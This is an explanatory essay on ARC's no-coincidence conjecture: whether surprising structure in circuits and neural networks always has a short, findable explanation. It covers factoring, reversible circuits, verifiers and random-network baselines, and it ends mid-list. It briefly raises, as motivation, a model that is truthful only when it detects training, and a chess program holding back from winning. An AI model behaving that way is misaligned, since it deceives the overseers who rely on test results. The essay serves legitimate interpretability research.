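# No-coincidence conjectures: whether every surprising structure in a neural network has an explanation, and whether it can be found

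## Having an explanation and being able to find it

A no-coincidence conjecture is a claim that when a circuit or neural network has a property that chance would almost never produce, something in its structure accounts for the property, and a fairly short string can describe that structure. The idea goes back to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed as an informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns his principle into a precise conjecture about circuits. Researchers at ARC, which works on making AI systems do what their builders intend, hope that something similar holds for trained neural networks.

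Their interest comes from a practical worry. Engineers can measure how well a network performs, but they can rarely say why. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that people who don't know the reason can't tell which change of circumstances would make the network stop working. For example, a model that answers truthfully throughout its testing may be truthful in general, or only when it detects that it is in training. The test scores are the same either way, and people want to know which case they are in before they trust the model in situations they have not tested.

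The existence claim is that every surprising property of a given kind has a short explanation. Gowers's principle and ARC's conjecture are both existence claims, though ARC reports that some researchers share the underlying intuition and others do not. The findability claim is that somebody can produce the explanation with a feasible amount of work, usually no more than it took to produce the network. Christiano, who heads ARC, judges the two claims separately. He thinks the existence claim is very likely to be right and puts the chance that the findability claim is right at "less than 50-50". The main grounds for doubting findability come from cryptography, where people deliberately build programs whose workings have a simple description that outsiders cannot feasibly recover.

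### Circuits and networks

A Boolean circuit is a fixed wiring of gates. Each gate takes one or two bits, computes an operation such as AND, OR or NOT, and passes the result along. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Circuits are convenient for studying coincidence because many mathematical statements can be restated as statements about a circuit's output.

Each unit in a neural network multiplies incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The largest networks have trillions of weights. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights, then repeatedly measures the network's error on a set of examples (the loss) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody picks the weights one by one, so there is no designer who could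 explain them.

A property counts as surprising when it would almost never hold under a simple probabilistic model of the object. Low loss is the standard example for neural networks, since a network with random weights has far higher loss than a trained one.

### The factors of 8051

Even a four-digit number can have an explanation that someone looks for and fails to find. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest, around 1960, that gave him five minutes to factor 8051. He was sure that the setters had a clever method in mind and spent a couple of minutes looking for it, then began trying divisors too late and missed the problem. The method was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, which is a difference of two squares, 90² − 7², and so factors into (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

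The pair (83, 97) explains why 8051 is composite, and one multiplication checks the explanation. It is also possible to learn that 8051 is composite without ever seeing the pair. By Fermat's little theorem, if *n* is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a* raised to the power *n* − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by *n*. Take *a* = 2 and compute 2 to the power 8050, keeping only remainders along the way, which takes twelve squarings and a few doublings. The result is 2274. Since it is not 1, the number 8051 cannot be prime, and nothing in the calculation points to 83 or 97. (The test is weaker in the other direction. Some composite numbers also give remainder 1.)

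So someone who has run the Fermat test knows that the number has factors, while someone who has the two factors can convince any doubter in a few seconds. Finding them is a further ability. The young Pomerance couldn't do it in the five minutes he had, although he rightly believed that a short answer existed and could have checked one at once.

The same facts can be expressed as a circuit that takes two seven-bit numbers and outputs 1 when their product is 8051. Of its 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible inputs, exactly two, (83, 97) and (97, 83), make it output 1.

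### Cheap to check, expensive to find

Finding the factors of a number this small takes little work too. Someone who tries the primes in order reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt. As the numbers grow, the difference in work between finding the factors and checking them grows too. Computer scientists describe this by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input in bits, which is 13 for 8051. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. Long multiplication of two *k*-bit numbers runs in polynomial time because it takes roughly *k*² steps. Trial division does not, because it has to go up to the square root of the number, which means about 2 to the power *k*/2 candidates for a *k*-bit number. At 2,048 bits, the number of candidates has 309 digits.

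NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, "Does this circuit output 1 on some input?" is in NP, because any input that makes the circuit output 1 is such evidence. P versus NP is, in essence, the open problem of whether evidence that is quick to check is always quick to find. Most researchers expect that it isn't.

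In the class coNP, every "no" answer has short, checkable evidence. The next odd number, 8053, is prime, so the corresponding circuit outputs 0 on all 16,384 inputs. Number theory provides fast tests that can confirm this. Nobody knows a form of short evidence that would work for every circuit that never outputs 1. The usual belief is that none exists, which would mean that NP and coNP are different. ARC's conjecture also concerns a statement that a circuit never does something, but it requires considerably less than NP = coNP.

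Cryptography needs one-way functions, which is a stronger requirement than having problems that are hard to solve. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on a randomly chosen input, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large random primes of equal length is a familiar candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle P versus NP, so any claim that an explanation is infeasible to recover rests on an assumption.

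The RSA cryptosystem relies on this candidate. Its user picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product. For a product of 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, which is trivial for any computer. Business Standard's *Explained* gives the accepted position that conventional computers have no known practical way to factor a properly generated key of this size. The largest published RSA challenge number factored by September 2026 had 896 bits.

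"Known" has to mean "published" here. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a joint statement in which US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat to it. The companies have restricted access to the findings and withheld their testing methods, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. Rumors that a laboratory can factor 2,048-bit keys remain unverified. If a fast factoring method did appear, the gap between checking and finding would have to be illustrated with another candidate one-way function.

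The owner of an RSA key knows the prime factors of its modulus because she chose them before multiplying them together, so she has the explanation from the start. Anyone else would have to factor the modulus, which takes vastly more computation than making the key did. The findability claim for neural networks likewise compares the computation needed to find an explanation with the computation used in training. Gradient descent complicates the comparison because it produces a network without giving anyone the explanation along with it.

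### Hard for which numbers

Factoring can be easy on average for one distribution of integers and hard on average for another. A worst-case claim is about every object of a kind, while an average-case claim is about typical draws from a stated distribution, so it can be true for one distribution and false for another. Bernstein (2006), in *Integer factorization*, points out that more than 70% of all integers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5 (the exact share is 11/15), so a single prime divisor of a random integer is usually easy to find. For a product of two primes, however, finding one factor is as hard as finding the complete factorization.

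The difficulty also depends on how complete an answer one wants. Trial division finds a factor of most numbers, as Pomerance notes, but factoring them completely is usually far harder. The small divisor 503 of 2²⁵¹ − 1 is easy to find, but the complete factorization came only in 1984, after 32 hours on a Cray supercomputer and about a century after mathematicians had proved the number composite.

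Even a number's form is a poor guide to how hard it is to factor. Like an RSA key, 8051 is a product of two primes of equal length. The difference-of-squares method factors it immediately because 83 and 97 are both close to its square root, about 89.7, but that method works well on only a small fraction of numbers. People who generate keys properly avoid such pairs. Similarly, if a cryptographer can build one network whose explanation nobody can find, the claim that explanations can always be found fails in the worst case, but it remains open whether ordinary training ever produces such a network.

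### What counts as an explanation

In this literature, an explanation is a string that describes the structure of a circuit or network. It is often written π and also called an advice string. A polynomial-time algorithm called the verifier takes the circuit or network together with the string, and accepts or rejects. The Alignment Research Center does not require that people be able to follow the string, because it thinks assuming that humans can understand the structures relevant to safety would be unsafe.

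A "short" explanation can also be far too long for a person to read. ARC's conjecture allows any length that is polynomial in the size of the circuit, and ARC suspects that a length close to the circuit's own size, up to logarithmic factors, would be enough. This is far shorter than a list of the circuit's outputs on all possible inputs, which doubles in length with every extra input bit. But for a network with a trillion weights, the explanation might still run to a trillion numbers.

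A verifier can accept a string that does not describe structure in any natural sense. For example, a verifier that runs the Fermat test needs only the number 2 to confirm that 8051 is composite, but that number does not reveal the factors. The pair (83, 97) does, and a verifier can check it by multiplying. ARC acknowledges that some verifier might likewise satisfy its formal conjecture using strings that have no natural reading as a description of the circuit.

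Explanations need not be proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) compares a proof verifier with what it calls a heuristic estimator. A proof verifier takes a statement and a proposed proof, and gives no verdict unless the proof settles whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator takes a statement and any number of arguments, and always returns a best guess, which later arguments can overturn.

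The number 8051 illustrates the difference. Suppose nobody has factored it yet and we want to estimate the probability that it is prime. Numbers of about this size are prime with probability near 1/ln 8051, or 11%. 8051 is odd, which doubles the estimate to 22%. It is not divisible by 3, which raises the estimate to 33%, or by 5, which raises it to 42%. Then someone notices that 8051 is 90² − 7², and the estimate drops to zero. Every step was sound, but the first three moved the estimate away from the truth. Christiano and colleagues do not expect even a good estimator to avoid this, but they want it to combine all the arguments it receives, so that reasons for and against a claim both count towards the final guess.

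An explanation that no person can read may still be useful, because an estimator can use it to answer questions. The discussion under *Returning to ARC* uses a chess program as an example. Given an explanation of the program, an estimator should be able to predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. In positions where the program holds back, the predicted chance of winning would fall, since any adequate explanation has to cover the mechanism by which trying leads to winning. The estimator would never output the sentence "the program is not trying to win", and no one could use the explanation to teach a person the rules of chess.

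## The conjecture that every surprising circuit has a short explanation

### Gowers's principle

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asks why mathematicians often hold firm opinions about statements nobody has proved. One of his examples is the belief that π is normal, which means that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. Each digit should appear a tenth of the time, and each pair a hundredth. People have computed 62.8 trillion digits without seeing any bias, but nobody has even ruled out that the digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on.

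Gowers believes π is normal because a bias in its digits would need a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits. His no-coincidence principle extends the need for a reason from π to every apparent coincidence in mathematics, though the reason may be an argument that falls short of a proof.

He also gives examples of apparent coincidences that turned out to have reasons. The number *e* raised to the power π√163 is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is less than a trillionth below a whole number. Number theorists can explain this by writing it as a series that begins with the whole number 640320³ + 744 and continues with extremely small terms. Another of his examples, (1 + √2)³⁰, is also very close to a whole number, and has a one-line explanation. Adding (1 − √2)³⁰ to it cancels the square roots and leaves a whole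 number, and (1 − √2)³⁰ is only about 0.000000000003.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) adds an example in which the reason is known but a full proof is not. Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes leaving remainder 3 on division by 4 usually outnumber those leaving remainder 1. Each kind makes up half of all primes in the long run, but the remainder-1 primes don't take the lead until 26,861. The usual heuristic explanation is that the count that balances evenly includes powers of primes as well as the primes themselves. Squares of odd primes always leave remainder 1, so the remainder-1 side needs fewer primes to keep the balance. Mathematicians can turn this into a proof only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

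A coincidence has to be large before the principle applies. The first thousand digits of π contain six 9s in a row, which would have a chance of about 1 in 1,000 if the digits were random. Gowers finds this surprising, but not enough to demand an explanation. The event must also have a simple description, since any particular string of six digits is as unlikely as six 9s. He bases the principle on mathematical experience and offers no justification for it, because he finds it mysterious that patterns in mathematics so often have explanations.

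One reader of ARC's proposal asked whether the principle was just the problem of induction. Jacob Hilton of ARC answered with a hypothetical case in which 11% of the first million digits of π are 3s. Someone reasoning by induction would expect the excess to continue, whereas Gowers's principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might or might not imply that it continues. If the excess continued for no reason, induction would have predicted correctly and the principle would be false.

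### The statement for reversible circuits

It is hard to argue about whether such an informal principle is true, so ARC looked for a formal version and found one in 2023. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. Such a circuit has as many output bits as input bits, and running it backwards from the output recovers the input.

Let *C* be a reversible circuit on 3*n* bits. The property P(*C*) holds when no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit *C* and an advice string π (a string of bits from here on, not the number), such that:

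- for every *C* with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of *C* makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, no π makes V accept.

ARC thinks the exact distribution of random circuits matters little as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well. As a concrete example, it gives a circuit with *n*² layers of *n* gates, where each gate acts on three bits. The wires are assigned to gates at random in every layer, and each gate is drawn uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

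To see how surprising P is, ARC treats a random reversible circuit as a random permutation of all strings of 3*n* bits. Researchers conjecture that no efficient test can tell the two apart once the circuit's depth is about *n*, up to logarithmic factors. An input that ends in *n* zeros has 2*n* free bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. A random permutation sends each of them to an output ending in *n* zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which gives 2ⁿ expected hits. The hits are nearly independent, so the chance that there are none is about

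(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so the expected number that do is 1,024. The chance that none do is about e^(−1024), or roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

The expected number of circuits that have P by chance also depends on how many circuits there are. At *n* = 10, ARC's distribution allows more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ choices of gates, so many circuits of that size could have P by luck alone. But as *n* increases, the chance shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. At *n* = 17 there are fewer than e^97,000 circuits, while the chance is about e^(−131,072). Hilton says P was chosen to be so unlikely that one would not expect even a single circuit to have it by chance.

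Some circuits still have P. The simplest applies a NOT gate to each of the 3*n* bits, so every input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. The reason it has P is obvious and fits in one sentence. The estimate e^(−2ⁿ) therefore understates how many circuits have P, because it does not account for structure. According to the conjecture, whenever the estimate is wrong in this way, a polynomial-length string can describe the structure responsible.

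### Two versions that failed

ARC first tried ordinary circuits that take *n* bits and return one bit, with the surprising property that the circuit returns 1 on every input. This version of the conjecture would be trivially true, because a verifier can satisfy it without using any explanation. The verifier runs the circuit on a few random inputs and accepts if it returns 1 each time. It accepts every circuit that has the property and rejects almost every circuit that behaves like a random function, since such a circuit returns 0 about half the time.

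Random circuits of ordinary gates also do not behave like random functions. An AND gate returns 0 on three of its four possible inputs, so it maps different inputs to the same output, and after enough layers very little information about the original input remains. Most sufficiently deep layered circuits therefore compute a constant, so it is not surprising when one always returns 1.

ARC next considered circuits that take 2*n* bits and return *n* bits, but never return all zeros. A random function of this shape would return all zeros on about 2ⁿ of its 2²ⁿ inputs. Finding one of those inputs by sampling takes about 2ⁿ runs, or about 10³⁰ for *n* = 100, so the sampling verifier no longer works. But deep circuits still tended to collapse into constant functions. Reversible circuits cannot collapse this way because their gates never map two different inputs to the same output.

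The choice of reversible gates matters too. The Toffoli gate, a standard example, flips one bit when two others are both 1. A commenter on ARC's proposal pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates leaves an all-zeros input unchanged. No such circuit has P, so a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture. ARC's distribution avoids this problem because seven-eighths of its 40,320 gates change the string 000.

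### What the one percent allows

Deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard: a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in coNP. ARC shows this by a construction that starts from an ordinary circuit *D* with *n* input bits and one output bit. The new reversible circuit takes three blocks of *n* bits, *x*, *y* and *z*. It leaves *x* and *y* unchanged, leaves *z* unchanged if *D*(*x*) = 1, and flips every bit of *z* if *D*(*x*) = 0. When *z* is all zeros, the output ends in *n* zeros exactly when *D*(*x*) = 1. So the new circuit has P if and only if *D* never outputs 1. (ARC's own note on the construction has this last step the wrong way round.)

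The two multiplication circuits from the factoring example have *n* = 14. The circuit for the prime 8053 never outputs 1, so the construction gives a 42-bit reversible circuit with P. The circuit for 8051 outputs 1 on (83, 97) and (97, 83), so its reversible circuit lacks P. Anyone who could decide P for all such reversible circuits could therefore decide whether any given circuit ever outputs 1. Other questions about reversible circuits are similarly hard. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) shows that it is coNP-complete to decide whether two reversible circuits are strongly equivalent, meaning that they act identically on all their bits.

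If V had to reject every circuit lacking P, instead of 99% of random circuits, an accepted π would be short, checkable evidence that a circuit has P. Because P is coNP-hard, every question in coNP would then have such evidence, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, an exact verifier exists. ARC shares the usual view that NP ≠ coNP, so it considers the difference between 99% and 100% essential.

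The 99% clause lets V accept many circuits that lack P, provided they are rare among random circuits. Hilton suggests that V could first count the gates of each type and accept any circuit whose proportions differ too much from those of a random one. It could also accept every circuit made by the construction above. A random circuit almost never leaves its first 2*n* bits unchanged, so V could accept the circuits for both 8051 and 8053 without determining which number is prime. Only the circuit for 8053 has P, but such errors use up almost none of V's 1% allowance.

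Some errors of this kind look unavoidable. ARC describes a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and permutes the other 2*n* with no visible structure. Only the 2ⁿ settings of the middle *n* bits matter, and each produces a hit with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of hits is one. The chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the 37% of these circuits that have P, but only luck may separate them from the rest. V must therefore accept a circuit just because its first *n* bits stay the same, which means it also accepts the 63% that lack P.

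An explanation in the conjecture's sense is therefore much weaker than a proof, because it only has to show that the circuit is unusual in a way that could lead to P, not that P holds.

### Why neither proof nor refutation is likely soon

ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, so those axioms can neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to rule out circuits that have P purely by luck and contain nothing for V to detect. ARC expects that ruling them out is impossible, even though they are implausible. It still thinks that researchers could realistically find a particular V that probably works, even if nobody could ever prove it.

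Refuting the conjecture would be hard for a different reason. The conjecture is true if NP = coNP, so a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

One commenter argued that no constructive counterexample could refute the conjecture. If somebody presented an infinite family of circuits with a proof that all of them have P, that proof, with small changes, could serve as the advice string for each circuit, and V could check it. Eric Neyman, who wrote ARC's proposal, agreed, but noted that somebody could still prove that every V misses some circuit with P, without exhibiting the circuit.

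As of October 2026, the conjecture has no known proof or refutation, and ARC has not worked directly on it for some time. A refutation that assumed a standard cryptographic conjecture would not have to settle P versus NP, and deliberately obfuscated circuits are an obvious place to look for one.

### The case for the conjecture

ARC's confidence, like Gowers's, comes mainly from experience. Mathematicians have met many apparent coincidences and have usually found reasons for the large ones. A circuit with P would be a far larger coincidence than any in Gowers's paper, so it would be strange if it had no explanation.

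This record is limited evidence about circuits. Gowers restricts his principle to sufficiently natural statements, and considers a statement more natural the less it depends on arbitrary constants. "Circuit *C* has P" depends on the full list of gates in *C*, which for *n* = 10 takes more than 15,000 bits to specify. Mathematicians also choose the objects they study, and may have learned to choose ones that have explanations. ARC tries to avoid relying on mathematical taste by comparing how unlikely a property is with how many objects somebody could have picked. In Hilton's example, a possibility takes 10 bits to specify and should hold 1% of the time. There are 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten should hold by chance, and nobody should expect reasons for them. The principle applies only when coincidences are more frequent than such a count predicts.

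Before turning to circuits, ARC tested the idea on graphs, where a statement of this kind can be proved. The random graphs have three groups of *n* vertices, and each pair of vertices from different groups is joined with probability about 1/√*n*. The number of triangles then averages about *n*^1.5, with a standard deviation of about *n*^0.75. A graph with more than about *n*^1.75 triangles exceeds the average by about *n* standard deviations, which is enough to make it surprising that any such graph exists. Hilton reports that a verifier running in linear time can accept all such graphs, given an explanation whose length is linear in the number of edges, while rejecting almost all random graphs. The time limit matters because a verifier with polynomial time could simply count the triangles. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents, which are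 quantities computed from matrices. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be interesting. The results show that the format of the conjecture is coherent, but they reveal little about circuits, which can carry out any computation.

The only direct evidence about circuits comes from trials at ARC. When a commenter asked why a circuit drawn at random from all those with P should have a short explanation, Neyman answered that ARC had generated small reversible circuits in this way, and that each had very obvious structure that made P hold. He did not say how large the circuits were or how many ARC examined. He added that the trials do not show what happens as circuits grow, and that his confidence about large circuits comes mostly from the chance estimate.

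Small circuits are also a weak test because they have too few gates to leave much room for structure that is hard to see. In addition, the trials sampled typical circuits with P, whereas the conjecture requires an explanation for every one. If someone could build a few circuits with P that no V recognizes at any polynomial length, the conjecture would fail, even if typical circuits had clear structure. Random sampling would almost never find these exceptions.

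Neyman acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. He has a doctorate from Columbia University's theory group and has discussed the conjecture with several professors in the field. ARC says that a refutation might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change its research direction.

### True for the wrong reasons

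The conjecture could also be true without supporting the idea behind it. As with the Fermat test on 8051, V might accept strings that do not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. Somebody might also find a clever sampling method that separates circuits with P from most random ones, as happened with ARC's first version. ARC says it would then revise the statement, because it cares about the informal claim that some internal structure explains each very surprising property. It considers the conjecture more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

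This asymmetry makes a refutation more informative than a proof. If some V satisfied the conjecture, researchers would still have to examine how it worked before concluding that circuits have explanations. A refutation would mean that no way of describing structure in polynomial length could cover every circuit with P while excluding most random circuits, unless ARC had made a mistake in formulating the conjecture.

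### Truths without reasons

Some critics reject the informal principle altogether. In the discussion of ARC's proposal, one argued that mathematics has patterns that hold for a very long time before they break, and true statements whose shortest proofs are astronomically long. He thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if no case ever combined the two. Hilton replied that a reason does not have to be a proof. Chebyshev's bias may lack an unconditional proof, but it has a convincing explanation, and V does not have to interpret π in any formal proof system.

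The critic thought that replacing proofs with weaker heuristic arguments would not solve the problem, because any system of heuristics strong enough to be useful would have its own Gödel statement, a truth the system cannot establish. He also cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that many facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. If a program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, for example, there may be no shorter way to explain why than to run it.

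A program that stops after 100 steps is not an outrageous coincidence, however, because many programs stop and each has to stop at some step. Wolfram's examples count against the conjecture only if they include facts that would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The argument from Gödel is more serious, but it works best against a verifier that has to get every case right. Suppose someone builds a circuit to search for a contradiction in a strong system of axioms, and converts it into a reversible circuit by the construction above. Whether the result has P may depend on a consistency statement that no available system can prove. V can accept it anyway, because a circuit that leaves its first 2*n* bits unchanged is plainly not random. For the objection to succeed, the critic would need circuits that have P and also look random to every V, and the argument from Gödel does not supply any.

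### De Bona's amplification

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. Neyman calls it a lazy way to avoid specifying how V's error rate should depend on *n*, the length of π and V's running time. He suspects that V could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. He also suspects that the error rate could be any ε above zero if π or the running time is allowed to grow as ε shrinks, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε. As the permitted error falls, V can flag fewer circuits as possibly structured, so it has to check more thoroughly whether the structure could lead to P.

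De Bona, a reader of the proposal, tried to derive the stronger version from the original in *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*. His argument starts from a verifier V₀ that satisfies the conjecture and wrongly accepts at most 1% of the circuits lacking P. An input that produces a hit is short evidence that a circuit lacks P. That input, together with a π that V₀ accepts, is short evidence that V₀ wrongly accepts the circuit, so wrong acceptance is a question in NP. Because lacking P is NP-complete, there is a polynomial-time translation *f* that turns each circuit *C* into a circuit *f*(*C*) that lacks P exactly when V₀ wrongly accepts *C*.

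The improved verifier V₁ accepts *C* only if V₀ accepts both *C* and *f*(*C*), each with its own advice. If *C* has P, V₀ does not wrongly accept it, so *f*(*C*) also has P. V₀ therefore accepts both circuits, and V₁ accepts *C*. If V₀ wrongly accepts *C*, then *f*(*C*) lacks P, so V₁ wrongly accepts *C* only if V₀ also wrongly accepts *f*(*C*).

To guarantee an improvement, De Bona has to assume that V₀ is not wrong about *f*(*C*) every time. He assumes that, for some fixed δ above zero, there is always a translation for which at least a share δ of the translated circuits lacking P fall outside the set of errors. He calls this Reduction-Regularity. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 − δ, so after *m* rounds the rate is at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)^*m*. If δ = 0.1, 88 rounds bring it below one in a million.

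If each translation can square the size of a circuit, 88 rounds multiply the exponent in the bound on V's running time by 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶. The bound is still polynomial for a fixed error rate, but it is too large to be of practical use. In general, De Bona's bounds on running time and on the length of π grow exponentially in 1/ε, which agrees with Neyman's guess.

Whether Reduction-Regularity is plausible depends on what translated circuits look like. De Bona finds it reasonable because a translation could go through an intermediate problem, which would probably remove whatever structure made V₀ err. ARC's construction gives some reason for doubt, because every circuit it produces leaves two-thirds of its bits unchanged, and V₀ may accept circuits with that kind of structure. If other translations also leave recognizable structure, V₀ could be wrong about all their outputs that lack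 P, and the extra check would achieve nothing. In the discussion under *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Hilton said he did not see why the assumption should be true.

De Bona thinks the amplified version should make people somewhat less confident in the original, and is inclined to think the conjecture false. Hilton finds the amplified version plausible if the resources required grow exponentially, so a derivation without the extra assumption would not much change his mind. De Bona had also mentioned that under stronger assumptions, the resources required might grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). Neyman pointed out that the conjecture would then become equivalent to NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so ε could be set below one over their number without requiring too many resources, and V would then never make a mistake. Neyman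 doubted that anyone could easily prove this equivalence, and De Bona conceded that the assumptions behind the slower growth were optimistic.

### Existence only

Amplification changes how often V may be wrong, but it does not provide a way to produce π, the string that V reads. The conjecture says that some π exists for every circuit with P, and it places no limit on the work needed to find one. If π is about as long as the circuit's description, trying strings in turn would be hopeless, because there are far more candidates than the 2²ⁿ inputs one would have to run to check P directly. A designer who built the circuit around a known structure might be able to write π down at once, while everyone else would have to work from the gates alone. The conjecture could therefore be true even if nobody could ever explain a circuit that somebody else had built. ARC's hope for trained networks also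 depends on the findability claim.

In a more precise variant of his principle, Gowers proposes that the greater a coincidence is, the easier it is to find its explanation, at least on average. Mathematicians rely on this when they treat their failure to find any reason for a bias in π as evidence that there is none. ARC's conjecture has no counterpart to this variant, and Gowers's discussion of P versus NP suggests the opposite. He argues that it would take something like a miracle for solutions that are easy to check to always be easy to find, and he sees no sign of a reason for such a miracle.

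## The same claim for trained neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could state its conjecture for reversible circuits because a random reversible circuit behaves almost like a random permutation, so one can calculate how unlikely the property P is. To make a similar claim about neural networks, somebody first has to work out how a network behaves when its weights are random. Otherwise, nobody can tell a surprising property from a common one. Hilton accepts the same condition for circuits, saying that if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had P, it would no longer make sense to think of P as an outrageous coincidence.

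### When random networks behave like random functions

A random function gives unrelated outputs on different inputs, however similar the inputs are. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) studied when a network with random weights comes close to this. Each unit in the network applies an activation function to the weighted sum of its inputs. They found that the outputs of a very wide network are nearly independent exactly when this function is nonlinear and its average value is zero over a standard normal distribution.

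In their setup every layer has *n* units, and the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. They set the spread of the weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink from one layer to the next. When *n* is large, the sums that enter the units are close to jointly normal over the random choice of weights. Jointly normal quantities are independent if their correlation is zero, so it is enough to follow the correlation *k* between the sums that two different inputs produce at the same unit. In the next layer the correlation is

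C(*k*) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where σ is the activation function, z is a standard normal variable, and z₁ and z₂ are two such variables with correlation *k*.

Dunbar and Aaronson write C(*k*) as a power series in *k* with nonnegative coefficients that sum to 1. The constant term is E[σ]²/E[σ²]. If σ has a nonzero mean, this term is positive, so even two uncorrelated inputs come out correlated, and adding layers never brings the correlation down to zero. If the mean is zero and σ is nonlinear, C(*k*) is closer to zero than *k* is, and the correlation decays exponentially with depth. A linear function through the origin also has mean zero, but it gives C(*k*) = *k*, so the correlation doesn't change with depth. The theorem also excludes inputs that are multiples of each other.

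Plain ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails the test because its mean output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, rather than zero. Two inputs that start with correlation 0.5 have a correlation of about 0.90 after ten layers of a very wide ReLU network. Subtracting 0.40 from every ReLU output fixes this, and ten layers then reduce the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.05. The S-shaped function tanh needs no shift, because its positive and negative outputs cancel. These results agree with earlier research suggesting that random tanh networks tend to compute complex functions and random ReLU networks tend to compute simple ones.

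Plain ReLU would make a poor baseline for the same reason that AND gates did in ARC's early attempts with circuits. Suppose the property is that no input makes every output negative. A deep random ReLU network gives almost the same outputs on all inputs, so if one input produces at least one non-negative output, the others probably do too. Most such networks therefore have the property, and it needs no explanation specific to any one network.

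The theorem is a limited foundation. It relies on an approximation that ignores effects of order 1/*n*², and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth. Even then, Dunbar and Aaronson establish only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small in the width, whereas for random reversible circuits of polynomial size it is exponentially small. They think a network might need exponentially large width for its outputs to be that close to independent.

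### A conjecture about random networks

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a network version of ARC's conjecture. The network has random weights, tanh activations, *n* inputs, *n* outputs and a depth proportional to log *n*. It has property P if none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. The verifier, the advice and the 99% clause are the same as in the conjecture for circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the network version is true.

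But their P, as worded, is not rare. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs makes all *n* entries negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the outputs behave as if independent, the chance that no input does this is about 37%, as it was for the circuits that leave their first *n* bits unchanged. (A tanh network without biases gives opposite outputs on opposite inputs, but the chance is the same.) A verifier cannot accept the 37% of random networks that have P and also reject 99% of all random networks. Random reversible circuits avoid this problem because they have 2²ⁿ relevant inputs.

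The wording is easy to repair by making P concern only the first half of the outputs. The expected number of hits would then be 2^(*n*/2), and for independent outputs the chance of none would be about e^(−2^(*n*/2)). But the theorem does not come close to establishing a chance that small, because even a polynomially small dependence between outputs could easily change the probability by far more than that. Showing that P is rare would require a further assumption, as it does for circuits.

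Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the conjecture for circuits is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. This seems too strong, since a few specially built exceptions would refute the conjecture. We can use random weights as a standard for judging how surprising a trained network is, but not to predict which of the many surprising networks gradient descent will find.

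### The matching sampling principle

People who want to rely on a trained network usually want to know an average, such as how often it gives a dangerous answer, and rarely need to know that something never happens on any input. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) restates the existence claim in terms of such averages, as the matching sampling principle.

Let M be an architecture, θ its weights, and M_θ(*x*) the number the network outputs on *x*, a random string of bits. The obvious way to estimate the average output is to run the network on random inputs. With 1/ε² samples, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, 10,000 samples give a typical error of half a percentage point.

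ARC's first attempt at the principle has three nested parts:

- for every architecture M there is an estimator G;
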